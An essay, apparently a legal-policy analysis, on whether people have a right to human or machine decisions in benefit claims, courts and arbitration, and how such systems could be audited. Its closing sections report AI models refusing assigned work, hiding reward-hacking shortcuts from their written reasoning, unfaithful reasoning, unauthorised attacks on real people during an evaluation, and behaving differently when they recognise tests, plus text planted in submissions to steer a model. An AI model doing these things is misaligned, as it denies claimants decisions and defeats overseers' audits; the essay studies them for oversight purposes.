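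Alternatively, dignity may mean respect for a person's own choices. American courts let defendants represent themselves for roughly this reason, even when a lawyer would do it better. On this view, the woman could waive her right to a human judge, and respect for her choices would also count in favour of letting her have a machine if one was available. So a waivable right to a human judge can rest on dignity only in this sense, which doesn't support a general ban on machine decisions.

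The second view is more convincing for a benefit claim. It would be strange to tell a woman who wants a quick answer about money that she degrades herself by asking software for it. The answer is less clear for a prison sentence, because other citizens also have an interest in how the state punishes people in their name.

A waiver must also be voluntary. In a United Nations (2025) report, Satterthwaite writes that states shouldn't require people with small claims to give up human adjudication, since these people may depend heavily on the money. She objects to compulsion, but Huq doubts whether a claimant who needs the money can freely consent to a machine decision, and that doubt applies to a waiver too.

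### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be the defendant. Citizens who judge each other on these terms are governing themselves, and a machine can't take part because nobody will ever put it on trial. They would accept robot judges only once robots could also be defendants. The argument would hold even if machines produced better results in every respect.

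Their main example is the criminal jury, and the argument fits juries better than professional judges. An American immigration judge is extremely unlikely ever to need asylum from another country, and a male judge will never be in the position of a pregnant woman whose employer has dismissed her. Few people think this disqualifies either judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that these judges are still subject to the law in general. They are, but that connection is much weaker than the one between a juror and a defendant.

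A disability judge could more easily end up in the claimant's position, since anyone can hurt their back. Yet some of these judges refuse nearly everyone and others almost no one, so that possibility doesn't seem to lead them to any particular standard of judgment.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that a state with AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. One purpose of role reversal may be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. Human judges need that check because they can favour people like themselves. If a machine decides, the check could apply instead to the people who write its instructions, provided they and their families are also subject to its rulings.

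This is a good answer if role reversal is only a means to something else, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks equal citizens simply ought to judge each other. It may also be hard to put into practice. The officials who designed Robodebt were formally subject to the same benefit rules as everyone else, but they were unlikely to be claiming student benefits.

### Someone who answers for the decision

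Opperman's judgment also appeals to responsibility. Judges swear an oath, have a duty to decide cases themselves, and are accountable for what they decide. The acting judge who cited the invented case may have to explain himself to a professional body. Although a machine can be switched off, it can't be held accountable in that way.

However, judges are less accountable than this suggests. The Nevada judge accused of leaving her ruling to AI was immune from the litigant's lawsuit. In South Africa, judges account for their decisions through their written reasons and don't have to disclose how they drafted them, according to Webber Wentzel. Courts also presume that judges keep their oath, so a litigant who suspects that a machine made the decision has almost no way to prove it. South Africa's judiciary is drafting a policy that would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution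 by generative AI. Jurors in American criminal trials normally give no reasons, and nobody disciplines them for reaching the wrong verdict.

The agency could instead name an official who answers for the machine's performance and who might lose his job if it wrongly refused too many people. Most judges face less accountability for their error rates. But the official would be accountable for the system as a whole, and if the woman asked him why he had refused her, he could only say that the machine had refused her and that it was usually right.

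Of the arguments that don't depend on accuracy, this one seems the hardest to answer, especially when the state is sending someone to prison. If the state does something serious to a person, it seems reasonable for her to expect that somebody has considered her case and is prepared to defend the result. An appeal to a human judge would meet that expectation, because a judge who upholds the machine's ruling takes responsibility for it. The judge would need the power to change the ruling, so the argument conflicts with a ban on overrides, but it gives much less reason to object to a machine making the initial ruling.

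### Reasons that didn't produce the result

A language model may give a good argument for a decision even if that argument isn't what produced the decision. It isn't obvious that this matters. A mathematical proof is valid regardless of how its author came to believe the theorem, and one could treat legal reasons the same way. If a claimant hasn't worked long enough to qualify for a benefit, a ruling that states this and cites the correct provision justifies the refusal, however the model reached it.

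This comparison works less well in close cases, where competent reasons can be given for either result. Suppose the model refuses her claim because of the dialect in her written statement, then produces a sensible paragraph about how much she can lift. The paragraph is a fair defence of the refusal, but a claimant with the same back problem who writes in standard English would have won. The woman can't challenge the real reason because she doesn't know it. In a close case, she therefore needs reasons that are good and that were the actual basis for the decision.

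Human judges don't always give the real reasons for their decisions either, as the war crimes experiment suggested, so a right to a human decision wouldn't guarantee a person the real explanation. How well anyone can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones is a technical question.

Huq doubts that the state generally owes people reasons. Trial judges often overrule an objection without explanation, and the US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear an appeal. Statutes can transform people's lives without stating an adequate justification. He argues that the modern state couldn't function if every official act needed proper reasons.

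Huq's examples are only loosely comparable to the disability claim. When the Supreme Court declines an appeal, a lower court has normally already explained its ruling. An overruled objection is one step in a trial that will end with a judgment or a verdict. Refusing someone an income is more like the judgment itself. Huq also accepts that officials may need sound grounds in welfare and criminal cases.

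He answers that machine decisions do have such grounds, because people supplied them when they chose the training data and the outcome to predict. This is convincing for coded rules, since the code shows why her claim failed. With a risk score or a language model, the designers' reasons may explain why the agency built the system but not why it refused her claim.

Courts have begun to treat false reasons as a serious fault in themselves. In July 2026, according to *FJL v TGO*, India's Supreme Court held that a decision relying on precedents fabricated by AI is no decision in law, and that other courts must set it aside whether or not the fabrications affected the result. The rule applies to human judges, but holding a machine to a lower standard would make little sense.

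### Mercy and empathy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that a judge who could have been the defendant is better placed to show it. They also think that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

The argument that a machine cannot show mercy has some force. Developers could program a machine to shorten the sentences of defendants who care for young children, but then every defendant who met the condition could demand the reduction. The reduction would be a lenient rule rather than mercy, which a judge is free to withhold.

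Huq argues that mercy is a poor foundation for a right to a human judge because nobody is entitled to it. He adds that mercy is increasingly rare in American criminal justice. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without a right to receive it. Prisoners can petition for a pardon, for example, and somebody ought to read the petition.

Pardons also show that mercy doesn't have to come from the judge. A state could let a machine set the sentence and have a human panel hear pleas for mercy afterwards. Human decision-makers don't reliably show mercy either, as parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal discovered. Mercy depends at least as much on whether the law gives someone the power to relent as on whether a human decides the case.

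The writer Virginia Eubanks argues that welfare systems without empathy are more likely to treat women and minorities unfairly. Huq agrees that prejudice is sometimes a failure of empathy. But he argues that giving officials more freedom to act on their feelings also frees prejudiced officials, whose bias is harder to correct than a machine's. He points to Britain's National Health Service as an example of compassion that works through an institution. The example is odd because patients receive much of that compassion in person from nurses and doctors.

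His concern about uneven empathy is reasonable, though. Empathy that helps a judge understand the evidence should make the judge's decisions more accurate, but if it changes the result for some other reason, a less likeable claimant can fairly object.

### What people think is fair

Chen and colleagues tested whether the public sees machine judges as less fair. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, sampled to be representative of the United States, and gave each of them one of three stories in which a man called John Smith loses his case. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the second, he asks for bail on a drug charge. In the third, he faces sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

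The researchers randomly varied three other features of the story. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the story described each as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't. The decision-maker used either a flowchart that anyone could follow or a method too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

On average, they rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human's. The gap didn't differ significantly between the three stories, although sentencing involves moral judgment and the camera refund doesn't. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, about a tenth of the scale's range.

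In the second experiment, a hearing raised the average rating by 0.29 points and an understandable method raised it by 0.30, which together is about the size of the gap between human judges and the algorithm. But both helped human judges about as much as they helped the algorithm, so the gap closes only when the algorithm offers people more than the human does. If the effects simply add up, an algorithm that offered both would score about 4.4, the same as a human who offered neither, while a human who offered both would score about 5.1.

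That could happen in the early stages of a disability claim. Examiners generally decide from the file, so a machine that let the woman speak and showed how it reached its result might seem as fair to her as an examiner. But it would probably seem less fair than the judge, who holds a hearing and gives written reasons.

Chen and colleagues also asked what people believed about each decision-maker. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the second experiment, and beliefs about whether it had considered all the relevant facts for 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong, unverifiable assumptions. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the gap reflects doubts about competence, which a good track record could reduce. People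 seem to care less about the distinctively human qualities that philosophers emphasise, at least when they are reading about someone else's case.

The participants were judging a stranger's case and had nothing at stake, which is a significant limitation. They also answered before most people had used a language model. In the hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, which is very different from a system that can ask him questions.

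Someone who expects prejudice from officials might also see this differently. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that computers could make the law seem more impartial, because people suspect judges of bias and know they come from a privileged class. The story of John Smith gave participants no particular reason to expect prejudice, so it isn't a good test of D'Amato's idea.

Governments have a practical reason to care about these perceptions, since people may be more willing to obey the law if they think its procedures are fair. Huq notes that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this. Even if the claim is correct, people can feel fairly treated when they are not. If a computer recorded the woman's testimony and then deleted it, she would have a serious complaint, though the computer would presumably earn the same higher rating as long as nobody found out.

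Feelings can mislead in the other direction too. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is partly habit, and that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation. He may be right, but people can also get used to bad treatment. If the woman is owed a hearing, what she says must be able to affect the result. The agency could check this by testing whether a judge's or a machine's rulings change when claimants add relevant evidence.

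## Who may choose the machine, and what does the choice cost others?

When the disability claimant chooses a machine, she gives up only her own right to a human judge. But if a tenant suing for a deposit has a right to a machine decision and the landlord has a right to a human one, the court can't honour both.

The law could require both sides to agree to the machine. Neither would then face a decision-maker they distrusted, but each could block the other. Suppose both expect a judge to award the tenant $1,000 and a machine to award $1,200. The landlord loses $200 by agreeing, so he will agree only if the machine saves him more than that in fees and trouble. Speed may not appeal to him, since he keeps the deposit until somebody orders him to return it. The two sides are more likely to agree if neither can guess which decision-maker would favour it. That is most likely when they sign the lease,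 before any dispute arises, but landlords usually write the lease, so the tenant may have little say in the choice.

If either side could insist on the machine, the landlord would have no veto. But whichever side expected to gain from the machine would choose it, and the other side would lose a human decision without having agreed to. A legislature could limit this by letting only individuals insist, and only against a company or a public body. A large property company can spread the cost of a few unwelcome rulings over hundreds of leases, which the owner of a single flat can't.

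The court could also have the machine rule first and let the loser take the case to a judge. Both sides would keep their right to a human decision, although the winner might wait longer for a final one. How much work this saves judges depends on how many losers accept the ruling. If 200 out of 1,000 appeal, judges hear 200 cases instead of 1,000, but if all of them appeal, the machine has only added a step. Charging a fee to appeal would reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter a tenant more than a property company.

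### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a ruling from a private decision-maker instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* announced a service in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have the case decided on documents alone. Each side files its arguments and evidence, then checks the software's summary of them. The software analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

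Humans make the decisions in the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator process, but it is still a useful test of the consent rule because both sides must opt in. If either side prefers ordinary arbitration, both get it, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

Hardly anyone opted in to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator at first. In *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?*, Maclachlan (2026) reports that the association's chief executive counted one case on the docket in February 2026. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had still issued no award by March, partly because both sides have to consent. The association has since opened the service to commercial disputes too. Its current description of the service, *AI Arbitrator*, doesn't give the number of cases or awards.

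It does give savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. But the association had published similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, as results of early testing, so they may not come from real disputes. It also told Bloomberg Government that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%.

The slow start doesn't show that construction firms distrust machines. The service was new and narrow, and contracts signed after the launch will take time to produce disputes. Firms already in a dispute are harder to sign up, because the firm holding the money has little reason to hurry.

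The association has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submission and produces a non-binding result. According to Quinn Emanuel, the association hopes this will ease scepticism. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, suggests that parties use it to try out their submissions. But a party that learns that the software would probably rule against it can refuse to opt in, so the simulator might reduce the number of disputes in which both sides opt in.

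### Would a court enforce a machine's award?

If the loser of an arbitration won't pay, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets the winner ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment that the state will enforce. The court can refuse on a few grounds, such as corruption, bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but it generally can't re-examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

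Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that courts can't confirm an award that no human made. He accepts that two parties can bind themselves by contract to follow a machine's ruling, just as they could agree to toss a coin or obey an astrologer. But in his view the ruling isn't an arbitration award under the Federal Arbitration Act. The Supreme Court gives the words of an old statute the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it, and in 1925 "arbitrator" meant a person. The grounds for refusing an award also seem written for human arbitrators, since nobody can bribe a program. The Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* that parties can't add to those grounds by contract, and Evans infers that they can't redefine "arbitrator" either.

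The law professor Imre Szalai relies on consent to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that merchants campaigned for the Act because they wanted to settle disputes quickly by a method they had chosen, and that a machine can provide this. Dimitrios Ioannidis likewise argues that federal law doesn't forbid AI arbitrators and that the parties' choice should decide the matter. Evans replies that the merchants wanted efficiency through human arbitrators, and that courts can't use a statute's general purpose to replace the method it prescribes.

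Evans probably has the stronger case before the current Supreme Court, which puts a statute's text ahead of its purpose, but some of his arguments are weaker. Unlike a coin flip, a language model's ruling can change with the evidence. *Hall Street* concerned a list of grounds that Congress had written out, whereas Congress never defined "arbitrator". At least one of those grounds does fit a machine, because software could exceed its powers by ruling on a question the parties hadn't submitted. Evans also argues that AI can only simulate judgment, but his reading of the statute doesn't depend on this, because it would exclude a machine however well it reasoned.

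If he is right, the winner could presumably still sue for breach of the agreement, but would lose access to the Act's quicker procedure. A firm that got its ruling a month sooner might then spend much longer collecting its money.

Many small disputes wouldn't reach a federal court. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quotes an 1853 Virginia ruling that an arbitrator's authority "cannot be delegated to an agent". The federal court didn't decide whether that rule applies to software. It dismissed the case in December 2025 because no question of federal law arose and less than $75,000 was at stake. The law professor David Horton thinks the Federal Arbitration Act covers only decisions by a person, which would leave each state free to allow or forbid machine arbitration. In January 2026, California's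 Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly.

Evans thinks the association's service is probably lawful because a human arbitrator makes the final decision. The arbitrator must have the evidence, expertise and time to assess the draft, and be free to reject it. Someone who only looks for obvious errors isn't acting as an arbitrator. This requirement may weaken the business model, since part of the saving presumably comes from human arbitrators spending less time on each case. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no invented citations. Sinnott, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that French law requires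 a human arbitrator, so an award might also face problems abroad.

If Congress did allow machine awards, Evans would require specific consent, and a clause in standard terms wouldn't count. This requirement matters because the association expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, where the company usually writes the contract. A customer who clicks "accept" to open an account agrees to a machine only by agreeing to the whole document.

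### Picking whichever would pay

When someone brings a claim against the state, there is no private opponent who could veto the machine. But letting claimants choose can change who wins even if neither decision-maker becomes more accurate. Suppose an official and a machine would each grant 50 of the same 100 claims, and would reach the same decision on 80 of the 100.

| | Official would grant | Official would refuse |
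|---|---:|---:|
| Machine would grant | 40 | 10 |
| Machine would refuse | 10 | 40 |

If the claimants can foresee both results, each picks whichever decision-maker would pay. A claimant loses only if both would refuse, so 60 win. The agency pays a fifth more claims than if either decision-maker had decided them all.

Claimants who can test their claims on the machine beforehand don't need to foresee what the official would do. They can choose the machine if it would grant the claim and the official if it wouldn't, and again 60 win. The result is the same if the machine rules first and all 50 claimants it refuses then ask an official for a fresh decision.

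The additional grants may or may not be correct. Let a be the number of sound claims among the 10 that only the official would grant, and b the number among the 10 that only the machine would grant. In these 20 cases, the number of correct decisions is:

official alone = a + (10 − b)

machine alone = b + (10 − a)

claimant's choice = a + b

Suppose the official and the machine would each grant 10 claims that the other would refuse, and every claimant chooses the one that would grant their claim. Choice then gets more of these 20 claims right than the official alone only if more than 5 of the machine's 10 are sound, and more than the machine alone only if more than 5 of the official's 10 are sound. If 7 in each group are sound, choice gets 14 right, compared with 10 for either decision-maker alone. If only 4 in each group are sound, choice gets 8 right, and either decision-maker alone still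 gets 10. For disability claims, nobody can work out how many in each group are sound without a reliable way of telling who is able to work.

Claimants won't be equally able to predict results either. Suppose half have lawyers who can predict both decisions, while the rest choose blindly. The first group wins 60% of its claims and the second 50%. If the legislature funds only 50 grants per 100 claims, and the agency cuts the number of grants to each group by the same proportion, the second group's success rate falls to about 45%, leaving it worse off because others had a choice that it couldn't use well.

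An agency could limit this by making people choose before they can test their claims, although lawyers who handle hundreds of cases would soon learn how the machine tends to decide. Giving everyone a free simulator would be fairer to people without lawyers, but it would cost the agency more.

### Choosing from the back of a queue

If a hearing takes a year and the machine takes an afternoon, a woman with no income may feel she has little choice. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale imagines an even more tempting offer, a contract that a state presents to people just before their disability benefits begin. They get an extra $20 a month. In return, the state may search their social media for signs that they can work, a machine decides whether to stop their benefits, and they can't appeal.

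This would be a poor bargain for most people. The bonus comes to $1,200 over five years, so someone receiving $1,500 a month in benefits would lose more from one month's wrongful refusal than she gained from the whole deal. Pasquale points out that a person in desperate need may give too little weight to a risk that is years away. She also can't judge that risk if the program is secret.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a state can't create an entitlement and then let officials remove it without fair procedure by defining it that way. Pasquale worries that states could get around this by offering an extra payment or faster service to people who waive fair procedure. He thinks courts should refuse to uphold such deals, and that in all but trivial or routine cases people should keep the right to state their case, have a human decide it, receive an explanation, and appeal.

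His contract is a strong argument against selling the right to appeal but a weaker one against letting a machine decide, because most of its danger comes from the surveillance and the lack of any appeal. If the woman could get a machine ruling this afternoon and still see a judge after a refusal, she would give up very little. Removing that option wouldn't make her freer, because she would just wait the year.

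The better objection is that the state is responsible for the hearing backlog. If the law entitles a claimant to a decision within a reasonable time, an agency that makes her give up the judge to get one is making her trade for something it already owes her. Pasquale compares such deals with plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor may threaten a defendant with a hundred years in prison and offer five to eight for a guilty plea. That comparison is a little unfair to the agency, since nobody created the backlog to push claimants towards a machine, but once the machine exists, the backlog helps anyone who wants people to choose it.

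Other claimants could gain or lose when some people choose the machine. If 1,000 people are waiting at an office that hears 100 claims a month, the last of them waits 10 months. If 400 people take the machine instead, the wait falls to 6 months. But if the agency then cuts its staff until the office hears only 60 claims a month, the wait goes back up to 10. A law that offered the machine could also set a maximum wait for a judge, which would limit how much the agency could save by making the remaining people wait longer.

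People who refuse the machine might also attract suspicion. Pasquale borrows the idea of "unraveling" from the legal scholar Scott Peppet. If a few job applicants list high grades on their CVs, the others lose little. Once half of the applicants do, employers start to assume the worst about the rest, until only those with the lowest grades have a reason to stay silent. Similarly, officials might wonder why a claimant insists on a judge, or a fraud-detection program might learn to flag her refusal as a warning sign. The agency could prevent the second problem by keeping refusals out of the data it uses to select people for investigation.

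### Two tiers

Claimants with savings can wait for a judge more easily than those without, so the poorest may end up with the machine. Private arbitration could divide in a similar way. Maclachlan describes a "K-shaped" market in which experienced human arbitrators keep the complex, expensive disputes while technology takes over the simpler, cheaper ones. An executive at one arbitration company told him that parties might try AI to save money on disputes worth less than $100,000.

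Whether the cheaper tier is unjust depends partly on how well it works. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, its users may get the better service, and the people paying for a human may be buying little more than reassurance. But wealthy and well-connected people are good at getting public services fixed, so the machine's faults could last longer if none of them faces it. A legislature could reduce this risk by sorting cases by the kind of question they raise instead of the person's means. For example, every contested parking ticket could start with the machine, regardless of the driver's wealth.

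### Costs to people outside the case

Huq considers how machine decisions could affect more than the people who choose them, by making state power easier to use and more concentrated, and by letting the law stagnate.

Officials now leave many minor offences alone because pursuing them takes time. Pasquale imagines a robot that recognises a trespasser's face, decides the case on the spot and texts him a fine. He also imagines a railway system that instantly enforces a judgment by banning the person from buying tickets for a year. Legislators may have accepted harsh penalties because they assumed officials would rarely impose them. Robodebt showed how many more demands a state can make when each one costs almost nothing.

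A right that only the individual can use avoids some of these problems. The disability claimant starts her own case, and a low-cost machine decision may get her money sooner. But an agency that has built a system to grant benefits could also use it to withdraw them, so the law would need to restrict withdrawals separately. Huq prefers to deal with such social effects directly, which makes sense here because one person's refusal to use the machine wouldn't stop the state from using it on everyone else.

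Relying on a single machine also concentrates power, which is harder to avoid. A government that wants hundreds of judges to become stricter has to persuade, pressure or replace them. When the US immigration courts lost 279 judges over two years, researchers could count the departures. A few officials could make a single machine stricter by editing its instructions, with no departures to count. A supplier could even do it by accident in a software update. Individual judges can also refuse to apply a rule they think unlawful, which gives an appeal court a chance to consider it.

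Private machine decisions might slow the development of the law, but the case for this worry is mixed. Courts often work out what a rule should mean when somebody brings an awkward case. If the parties to those disputes chose a private machine, appeal judges might never see them. The association trained its tool on about 1,500 past cases, so the tool may also tend to repeat old answers. But ordinary arbitration already keeps most disputes out of public view, and few deposit claims would ever have become precedents. A language model can also suggest a new reading of a rule, though that reading has no authority over later cases unless a court or legislature adopts it. Allowing appeals to a judge would preserve much of the courts' role in developing the law, provided some people could afford to bring them.

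### People who get no decision at all

Supporters can fairly object that this discussion compares the machine with a judge whom many people never reach. A tenant owed a $900 deposit may give up because a lawyer would cost more than that and she would lose wages by spending a day in court. Even Evans accepts that many small disputes now go unresolved and that automated processes might settle them. Maclachlan reports that millions of people already use AI tools for legal help.

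For people who would not otherwise go to court, a machine could be less accurate than a judge and still be a large improvement. Suppose landlords wrongly keep 100 tenants' deposits. If 20 tenants sue and judges decide 90% of their cases correctly, 18 get their money back. If a free online machine attracts 80 tenants and decides 80% of their cases correctly, 64 do.

This example leaves out the people being sued. Free decisions would also attract tenants with bad claims, and landlords would wrongly lose some of those cases. A company that buys old debts could file thousands of claims in a day against people who won't see the notice or know how to answer it. The same system that gave tenants access to justice could therefore produce a great many judgments against these people, unless the machine required proof of each debt even when nobody replied.

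The access argument also counts against requiring both sides to agree, at least for small claims. The landlord who kept the deposit would refuse. It would help the tenant much more to let the machine rule first, let either side appeal to a judge, and have the court waive the fee for people who can't afford it. She would also need a way to collect, because a landlord who ignored her letters may ignore the ruling too.

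## What would the right require of the system's alignment and auditing?

A right to a machine decision offers little protection unless a court can tell whether the agency has respected it. Huq's standard, a well-calibrated machine decision, is too vague for a judge to apply to an individual disability appeal. Judges need narrower duties that specify what the agency must do or prove. The agency could meet many of these duties today if it spent the money, but a few are currently impossible to meet.

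### Whose law the machine follows

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the aims its designers gave it and no others. For a machine that decides benefit appeals, the aim is to apply the law as it stands. The machine can fail because its instructions misstate the law or because it doesn't follow them.

Suppose staff tell the model to disbelieve a claimant's account of her pain unless a scan explains it. The agency's own regulations forbid officials to reject her account of how bad the pain is solely because the objective medical evidence doesn't support it. So that one instruction, though it may sound like ordinary caution, would in effect change the law for everyone whose appeal the machine decides.

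The agency should therefore have to publish the full instructions, name the official who approved each change and keep the old versions, all of which it could do now. A court could then compare the instructions with the statute and regulations, which is ordinary work for judges. Publication might help some people tailor their claims, but the agency already publishes the manual its examiners use.

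A bias in the agency's favour is harder to find, because nobody has to write it down. The agency runs the machine and also pays the benefits, so mistaken refusals save it money. An auditor could submit the same files twice, adding an irrelevant memo about a budget shortfall to one copy, and check whether the memo leads to fewer awards. The auditor could also compare each new version with the old one. If an update changes 400 rulings in a set of 10,000 test files, and about half the changes favour claimants, the cause may be random variation. If 300 awards become refusals and only 100 refusals become awards, the machine has become stricter. The old version may have been too generous, but the agency should have to explain the change before using the new one.

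A model may also have picked up aims in training that nobody intended. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for one such aim on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused to engage with the work. An agency could commission similar tests on benefit appeals, and should count refusals as failures, since a claimant whose file the machine won't process gets no decision. These tests cover only the aims that somebody thought to look for, so while a court can order the agency to run them, it can't yet demand proof that the machine has no hidden aims.

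### Compared with judges on the same files

If the law requires the machine to do at least as well as officials, an audit must compare their decisions on the same files. Comparing their ordinary caseloads would be misleading, because the agency might send the machine the easy claims.

In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, the machine corrected 120 of the judges' errors and made 70 new ones. Only those 190 files distinguish the two. If the machine and the judges were equally good, each of the 190 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the typical size of a chance difference would be:

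√(120 + 70) ≈ 14

The actual difference was 50, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 100 files, the same rates would give 12 corrections and 7 new errors, a difference of 5. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 4 with that few files, so the agency would have proved very little.

Checking error rates by group takes many more files. If 2% of claimants have a rare spinal condition, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them. A machine that wrongly decides 14% of such cases would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agency would have to collect extra files from people with unusual conditions, and for the rarest conditions there may never be enough.

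These calculations require someone who can mark the rulings right or wrong. If nobody can, the best substitute is probably a panel of experienced judges who decide each file without seeing the machine's ruling or each other's. The rate at which the judges agree with one another is a realistic target for the machine. If two judges agree on 75% of files, a machine that agrees with a judge on 75% is behaving much like another judge, and demanding 95% would be unreasonable. However, agreement doesn't show that anyone is correct, and a machine that decided better than the panel would be marked down where it differed from them.

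The panel could also read rulings by machines and judges in the same format, without knowing which was which, and note specific faults such as applying the wrong legal test or overlooking a doctor's letter. Experts can often agree about such faults even when they disagree about who should win. This would be more informative than asking which ruling they found more persuasive.

Sending the panel a random sample of all rulings every month, including those that nobody challenged, would measure errors better than counting reversals on appeal. Courts already record reversals, but claimants rarely appeal when they win, so the count misses most mistaken awards. Some reversals also result from new evidence rather than a mistake in the original ruling, and an agency could lower its count by making appeals harder.

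An agency could do all of this now. A court could then enforce a rule that the machine's marks from the panel must be no worse than those of judges, but not a duty to be correct about how much pain a person should work through, because nobody could prove a breach of that duty.

### The same claim in other words

Experiments have found that language models' answers can vary with the wording and order of a case, so an auditor should test the system by changing such details. The auditor might replace the claimant's name, put her statement into standard English or move a doctor's letter from the front of the file to the back. None of these changes should alter the ruling. Some rulings will change even when the machine runs again on an identical file, so the auditor has to subtract that background rate. If 3% of rulings change on a plain rerun and 5% change when the name is changed, the name accounts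 for roughly 2 percentage points.

A court could enforce a maximum for that gap, and the test requires little beyond computing time. Rewording needs care because it can alter the facts. "I can't sit for more than twenty minutes" doesn't mean the same as "I find sitting uncomfortable". A consistent machine can still be wrong, so this test can't replace the comparison with judges.

Some submissions may contain text written to steer the model rather than inform it. The claimant may not know the text is there, because her representative or a website template could have supplied it. Independent testers should try to manipulate the system before the agency uses it and after every update, and report how often they changed a ruling. The agency should then have to fix the weaknesses they found or stop using the system for the affected cases. Testers can't prove that no weakness remains, so the law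 can require testing and repair but not immunity to manipulation. If a file looks manipulated, the system should send it to a person instead of automatically finding fraud, as Michigan's software did.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model produces its ruling through an enormous number of arithmetic operations on the text it receives. Any reasoning it writes first affects the ruling, because later words depend on earlier ones, but that reasoning doesn't record the operations. The woman's dialect could influence the result without being mentioned in that reasoning. Training rewards text that scores well, and a true account of what caused the answer gets no extra reward unless somebody can check it.

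Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer by adding a hint about the answer to the question. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, looked at cases where such a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but an auditor could use the same method on benefit appeals.

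Penalizing unwanted content in a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In training, a model may learn to pass a task's checks by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied its shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

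Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably suppressed them in the first run. That run was small and wasn't used in any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

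A benefits agency could make the same mistake on purpose. If an auditor found the words "the claimant writes poorly" in the model's reasoning, the agency might train the model not to write such things. The reasoning could then look respectable while the model went on refusing claims just as unfairly. The law should therefore forbid the agency and its supplier from rewarding or penalising the reasoning for how it reads, and require them to keep it for auditors. They could comply today, though an auditor would need the supplier's training records to confirm it.

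An auditor can also test the reasons given in a particular ruling. If the machine refused the woman's claim because she can lift 20 pounds, the auditor could change the figure to 5 and run the file again. If she still loses, either the lifting limit didn't decide her case or some other reason was enough by itself, and the ruling should have given that reason. Changing facts that the ruling doesn't mention should not change the outcome.

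Such tests can expose a false reason, but they can't show that the stated reasons are complete, because nobody can vary every feature of a file. Coded rules can meet a full duty to give faithful reasons, but language models can't yet. Judges can't prove that their reasons are complete either, and no auditor can have a judge decide the same case a hundred times with one fact changed. For now, a court could require a language model's reasons to be legally sufficient and to pass specified tests.

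### Audits that resemble real cases

Audit results are only useful if the machine behaves the same way outside the audit. AISI's *Incident Report* shows why this is a concern. It describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 during which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

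In a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario. Newer models from Anthropic attacked less often than Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident, but their output also more often included statements that they were in a test. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better partly because they recognise tests, and it is hard to know how much each explanation contributes.

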